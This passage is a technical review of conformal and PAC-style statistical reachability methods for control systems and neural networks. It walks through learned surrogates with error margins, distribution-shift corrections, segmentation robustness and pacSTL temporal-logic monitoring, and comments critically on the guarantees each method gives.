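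One of the three case studies is a magnetic levitation controller that a previous study had found, in random simulations, to meet its requirement with high probability. Those simulations drew the reference position from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.7. Fan and colleagues sampled the reference uniformly and found that the requirement held between 0.5 and 1.4 but failed between 1.4 and 2.7. They suggest that unlucky sampling could make random testing miss violations. That is hard to accept here, because about 65% of the normal distribution lies between 1.4 and 2.7, so random tests would have found violations often. A difference in set-up or an error in one of the studies seems more likely.

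The guarantee holds for any number of samples, which Fan and colleagues see as an advantage, but with few samples it holds only on average. They ran 40 simulations per region on a lane-keeping controller, which leaves 20 for calibration. The 95% bound is then the largest of the 20 scores, and its true coverage is below 95% for 36% of calibration sets. The algorithm also accepts a region only when d is small enough, which favours calibration sets that give a small d by chance. The average coverage among certified regions could therefore be lower than 95%.

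### A learned network plus an error margin

In 2023, Navid Hashemi, Xin Qin, Lars Lindemann and Deshmukh extended the idea from a single number to the whole set of states a system can reach. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, describe the method and improve it. It has four steps:

1. Simulate many trajectories from random initial states.
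2. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to predict the trajectory from its initial state.
3. Compute the surrogate's reachable set with star sets, using the NNV toolbox.
4. Simulate new trajectories, compute a conformal bound on the surrogate's error, and enlarge the set by that bound in every direction.

Each prediction lies in the surrogate's reachable set, so a trajectory within the error bound of its prediction lies in the enlarged set. The enlarged set therefore contains a new trajectory with at least the chosen probability. It is also a star set, with one extra predicate variable for each error. Unlike the variables of a ProbStar, its variables do not need distributions, because the guarantee comes from the samples.

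In the scalar control loop from the closed-loop section, suppose the verifier can run the system but doesn't know its equations. It trains a surrogate with a single ReLU and obtains

x₂ ≈ 1.4x₀ − 0.95 ReLU(x₀ − 1).

For x₀ between 0 and 2, the surrogate's outputs range from 0 to 1.85. Its largest error is 0.06, at x₀ = 1, where the Gaussian is densest. The 990th smallest of 999 calibration errors would therefore typically be just below 0.06. Widening the surrogate's range by 0.06 on each side gives −0.06 to 1.91, which contains a new x₂ with probability at least 99%. The true range is 0 to 1.83.

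Noise needs no special treatment because the errors already include its effect, as in the experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, where random disturbances act on the system at every step. Handling noise this way avoids the high-dimensional integrals that it would add to a ProbStar analysis.

### One score for a whole trajectory

A trajectory with n state variables over K steps has nK components, and a separate error bound for each one does not guarantee the same coverage for the whole trajectory. A quadcopter with 12 state variables has 1,200 components over 100 steps. If each stayed within its bound with probability 99% and the errors were independent, only about six trajectories in a million would stay within all 1,200 bounds.

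The 2023 version used a union bound, which is valid for any dependence between the errors. The probability that at least one component leaves its bound is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so a total miss rate of ε allows each component a rate of only ε/(nK). For a 99.99% guarantee on the quadcopter, that is one miss in 12 million. By the calculation in the 2024 paper, this takes at least 24 million calibration trajectories.

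The 2024 version uses a single score for each trajectory, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_{nK}R_{nK}),

where R_j is the size of the error in component j. If R stays below its conformal bound R*, every component stays within R*/α_j at the same time. The weights put positions, angles and speeds on a common scale, and the program must fix them before it calibrates. For 99.99%, about 10,000 calibration trajectories are then enough.

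Hashemi and colleagues also train the surrogate to minimise a high quantile of R instead of the usual mean squared error, and they learn the weights α_j together with the network. Minimising the mean squared error can leave a few very large errors, and the conformal bound depends on those. On a noisy two-variable system, their method gave tighter reachable sets than minimising the mean squared error.

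The largest test in the 2024 paper is the quadcopter controlled by a neural network. The surrogate maps 12 initial values to 1,200 outputs through hidden layers of 200 and 400 neurons. Training used 40,000 trajectories and took about two hours. The reachability analysis split the initial set into 64 parts, applied the triangle relaxation to each, and took 160 seconds. With 20,000 calibration trajectories and a target of 99.99%, the score stayed below its bound in 99.99% of 300,000 new trajectories. The enlarged set contained all 10,000 trajectories checked against it.

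The measured coverage matches the 99.99% target, but the true coverage depends on the calibration set. The bound is the second largest of 20,000 calibration scores, so about 41% of calibration sets would give a true coverage below 99.99%. For 95% of calibration sets, the true coverage would be above 99.97%.

### When the simulator differs from the real system

Conformal inference assumes that new samples come from the same distribution as the calibration samples, but simulated trajectories usually follow a different distribution from those of a real machine. Hashemi and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.04, a score that stays below its bound with probability 99% in simulation does so with probability at least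 95% in reality. A user who wants 95% therefore calibrates for 99%, plus a small correction for the finite sample.

Only the distribution of the scores matters, and it can't shift more than the distribution of the trajectories does. To test the correction, Hashemi and colleagues made the noise stronger than in the calibration data. The table shows how often the score of a new trajectory stayed below its bound. The third system is a time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, an unstable two-variable system.

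| System | Target | Allowed shift | Estimated shift | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, stronger noise | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

All three miss their targets without the correction, and exceed them with it because it accounts for the worst possible shift of a given size.

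The correction is hard to use with high coverage targets, because no guarantee is possible once the shift is as large as the allowed miss rate. A shift of 0.01 therefore rules out a 99% guarantee, and total variation distances are often much larger. If a Gaussian input has a standard deviation 50% larger than assumed, the distance is 0.19. The scores may shift less, but a user can only find out by sampling the real system. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the shift from 300,000 trajectories, which is easy when the "real" system is another simulator, but with a real quadcopter the allowed shift would be mostly a guess.

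ProbStars also depend on an assumed distribution. StarV has no correction for a wrong one, but a user who learns the right mean and covariance only has to recompute the integrals.

### Shorter segments and rotated boxes

A surrogate that predicts 1,200 outputs is slow to train and too large for exact star set analysis. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) cuts the trajectory into segments and trains a separate small network for each. Every network predicts its segment directly from the initial state, so errors don't build up across segments and the networks can be trained in parallel.

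They also change the shape of the error margin. The 2024 method enlarges the set by a box centred at zero and aligned with the coordinate axes, which is larger than necessary when errors are correlated. For example, if two errors lie between −1 and 1 and stray at most 0.1 from the diagonal where they are equal, the aligned box has an area of 4, while a box along the diagonal needs only about 0.57. The new box is centred at the average error and rotated using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The program computes the centre and rotation from training data, so the calibration scores remain valid.

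The 2025 experiments cover much longer horizons:

| System | Time steps | Networks | Training / calibration trajectories | Target | Star method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 100 | 100 | 42,000 / 20,000 | 99.99% | exact |
| Quadcopter, long horizon | about 4,500 | 451 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 99.99% | exact |
| Powertrain, 27 variables | 4,000 | 400 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 95%, with a shift of up to 0.04 | triangle relaxation |

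On the two long horizons, each network covers about ten steps through interpolation. The powertrain model switches between three modes and is highly sensitive to noise. A single score covers all 108,000 components of its trajectory. Its initial set was too large for exact star sets, although each network had only 54 hidden neurons.

The segments have a drawback for temporal logic. Hashemi and colleagues join the segment sets by giving each one its own copy of the predicate variables, so the combined set loses the constraint that all segments start from the same initial state. In the scalar loop, with separate segments for x₁ and x₂, the combined set would contain a trajectory with x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 0.1, which the system can't produce and a ProbStar trace excludes.

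### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pavement, and may have millions of outputs. Hashemi later worked on these networks with Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University. Their first method trained a small ReLU surrogate and enlarged the surrogate's star set, as in the work on trajectories. It worked only when few pixels could change, because NNV ran out of time or memory on larger input sets.

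Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, replace the trained surrogate with a *clipping block*. They run the original network on up to 4,000 random perturbations of an image and take the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set containing them. The surrogate is the original network followed by a projection onto this hull, so its reachable set is the hull, and no layer-by-layer propagation is needed. The error is the distance from a new output to its projection. Projection in millions of dimensions is too slow, so they first use PCA to reduce the outputs to their main directions of variation. The conformal bound also covers the error this reduction introduces.

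These conformal methods give a two-level guarantee: a coverage level and the confidence that the particular calibration set achieves it. With 8,000 samples and the second-largest score as the bound, the coverage is at least 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. This holds because, if a bound had a miss rate of 0.1% or more, the chance that at most one of 8,000 samples exceeded it would be at most about 9e⁻⁸, or 0.3%.

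| Images | Network parameters | Output values | Calibration samples | Coverage / confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% / 99.7% | 3.5 min |

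The Cityscapes experiments used a plain conformal box around the outputs, without the clipping block. Full enumeration is far from feasible for these networks.

The method then classifies a pixel as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label. The guarantee applies to perturbations drawn at random from a stated distribution, although Hashemi and colleagues call them adversarial. An attacker who searches for the worst perturbation could find one in the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover.

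### Depth and the sources of looseness

The calibration scores compare only the final outputs of the real system and the surrogate, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores whatever their depth. Depth therefore adds no propagation error, whereas each layer adds slack with the triangle relaxation and can discard more probability with ProbStar filtering. A deeper network does take longer to run, and in the segmentation experiments running time depended mainly on how long the network took to process an image.

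The looseness comes from other sources, two of which appear in the scalar loop. First, the surrogate's reachable set covers every initial state, however unlikely. About 99% of initial states lead to an x₂ below 1.72, but the set extends to 1.85 before any enlargement. Second, the method adds the error bound of almost 0.06 at both ends, although the surrogate is off by only 0.02 at the top and not at all at the bottom. A poorly trained surrogate, a badly shaped error box and the triangle relaxation on the surrogate can each add more looseness.

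The quadcopter results suggest that the total can be large. In the second shift experiment without the correction, half the trajectories broke the error bound, but all 10,000 that Hashemi and colleagues checked were inside the enlarged set. A trajectory that strays from its own prediction can still lie close to the prediction for some other initial state. The van der Pol experiment started from a square only 0.005 wide, so a trajectory that strayed had hardly any other predictions to lie close to. The set contained 56.5% of trajectories, about the same as the 55.7% that obeyed the bound.

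### From coverage to a violation probability

If a conformal set with 99% coverage doesn't touch the unsafe region, the violation probability is at most 1%, because every violating sample lies outside the set. The set gives no bound if it touches the unsafe region, even at one corner.

In the scalar loop with an unsafe region of x₂ ≥ 1.536, the conformal set overlaps the unsafe region, so the method gives no answer, while the ProbStar calculation gives a violation probability of 0.114. If the unsafe region starts at 1.88, the true violation probability is 0, but the conformal set still overlaps the region. If it starts at 1.95, the conformal method certifies a violation probability of at most 1%. The ProbStar calculation gives 0 in both of these cases, but it requires the equations of the loop and a Gaussian initial state.

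A finer surrogate can't help if violations are more common than the coverage target allows. Full enumeration gives a violation probability of 4.45% for ACAS Xu network 3-1, so every set with 99% coverage must contain some violating outputs. A user could lower the target to 95%, but the most they could then show is that the violation probability is no higher than 5%.

Conformal inference needs many samples to bound the probability of rare violations. Full enumeration gives a violation probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for network 5-3. A conformal bound that small would take about 550 million calibration runs, as many as plain Monte Carlo sampling needs on average to find one violation, and the reachable set would still have to avoid the unsafe region. Conformal inference therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for rare events, but it helps when the user wants a set to reuse for many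 properties or when the system is a black box.

For a single fixed property, counting violations in random simulations needs no surrogate, star set or error box and usually gives a tighter bound.

### Temporal logic over learned sets

*pacSTL* (November 2025) combines learned reachable sets with temporal logic. The sets have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee with the same two levels as the segmentation guarantee. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues avoided conformal methods, which usually guarantee coverage only on average over calibration sets. They use 1,500 simulated trajectories to fit an ellipsoid to the states at each time step, then count how many of 1,500 new trajectories leave the resulting tube at any step.

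To evaluate a formula, the program finds the lowest and highest robustness of each basic inequality over each ellipsoid, then combines these ranges using STL's minima and maxima. The formula holds for every trajectory inside the tube if the final range is entirely positive and fails for all of them if it is entirely negative. If the range contains zero, the result is "undefined".

In one test, the formula requires a quadrotor to stay below 1.5 metres, rise above 0.85 metres within the first second and avoid moving and turning fast at the same time. The robustness range was 0.035 to 0.131, so the formula holds with probability at least 90.9%. The chance that unrepresentative test samples make this bound wrong is at most 10⁻⁹. Computing the range directly from the robustness of simulated trajectories gave a narrower one, 0.063 to 0.120, with a higher probability of at least 97.8%. But the direct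 method took 6.6 seconds, mostly for simulation, and has to start again when the formula changes. Evaluating a new formula on the existing tube took 0.4 seconds.

The 90.9% guarantee is very conservative. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues simulated another 150,000 trajectories, and the robustness of every one fell inside the predicted range. Even if all 1,500 test trajectories had stayed inside the tube, the guarantee would have been at most 98.6% at that level of confidence. The tube also doesn't record which state at one step leads to which state at the next, so the worst points of different ellipsoids may belong to different trajectories.

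Unlike ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL), *pacSTL* accepts nonlinear dynamics, unbounded noise and quadratic inequalities, such as a limit on total speed. It gives no probability when the result is undefined, which is the case where ProbStarTL is most useful. Like ordinary conformal inference, it assumes the distribution stays the same between sampling and deployment.

The second test is a runtime monitor for two vessels approaching head-on. The tube for the other vessel comes from simulations run in advance, and the monitor shifts and rotates it to match the current encounter, so each evaluation takes 82 milliseconds. The formula describes a developing collision risk. A cautious vessel starts to evade when the upper end of the robustness range becomes positive, and a less cautious one waits until the whole range is positive.
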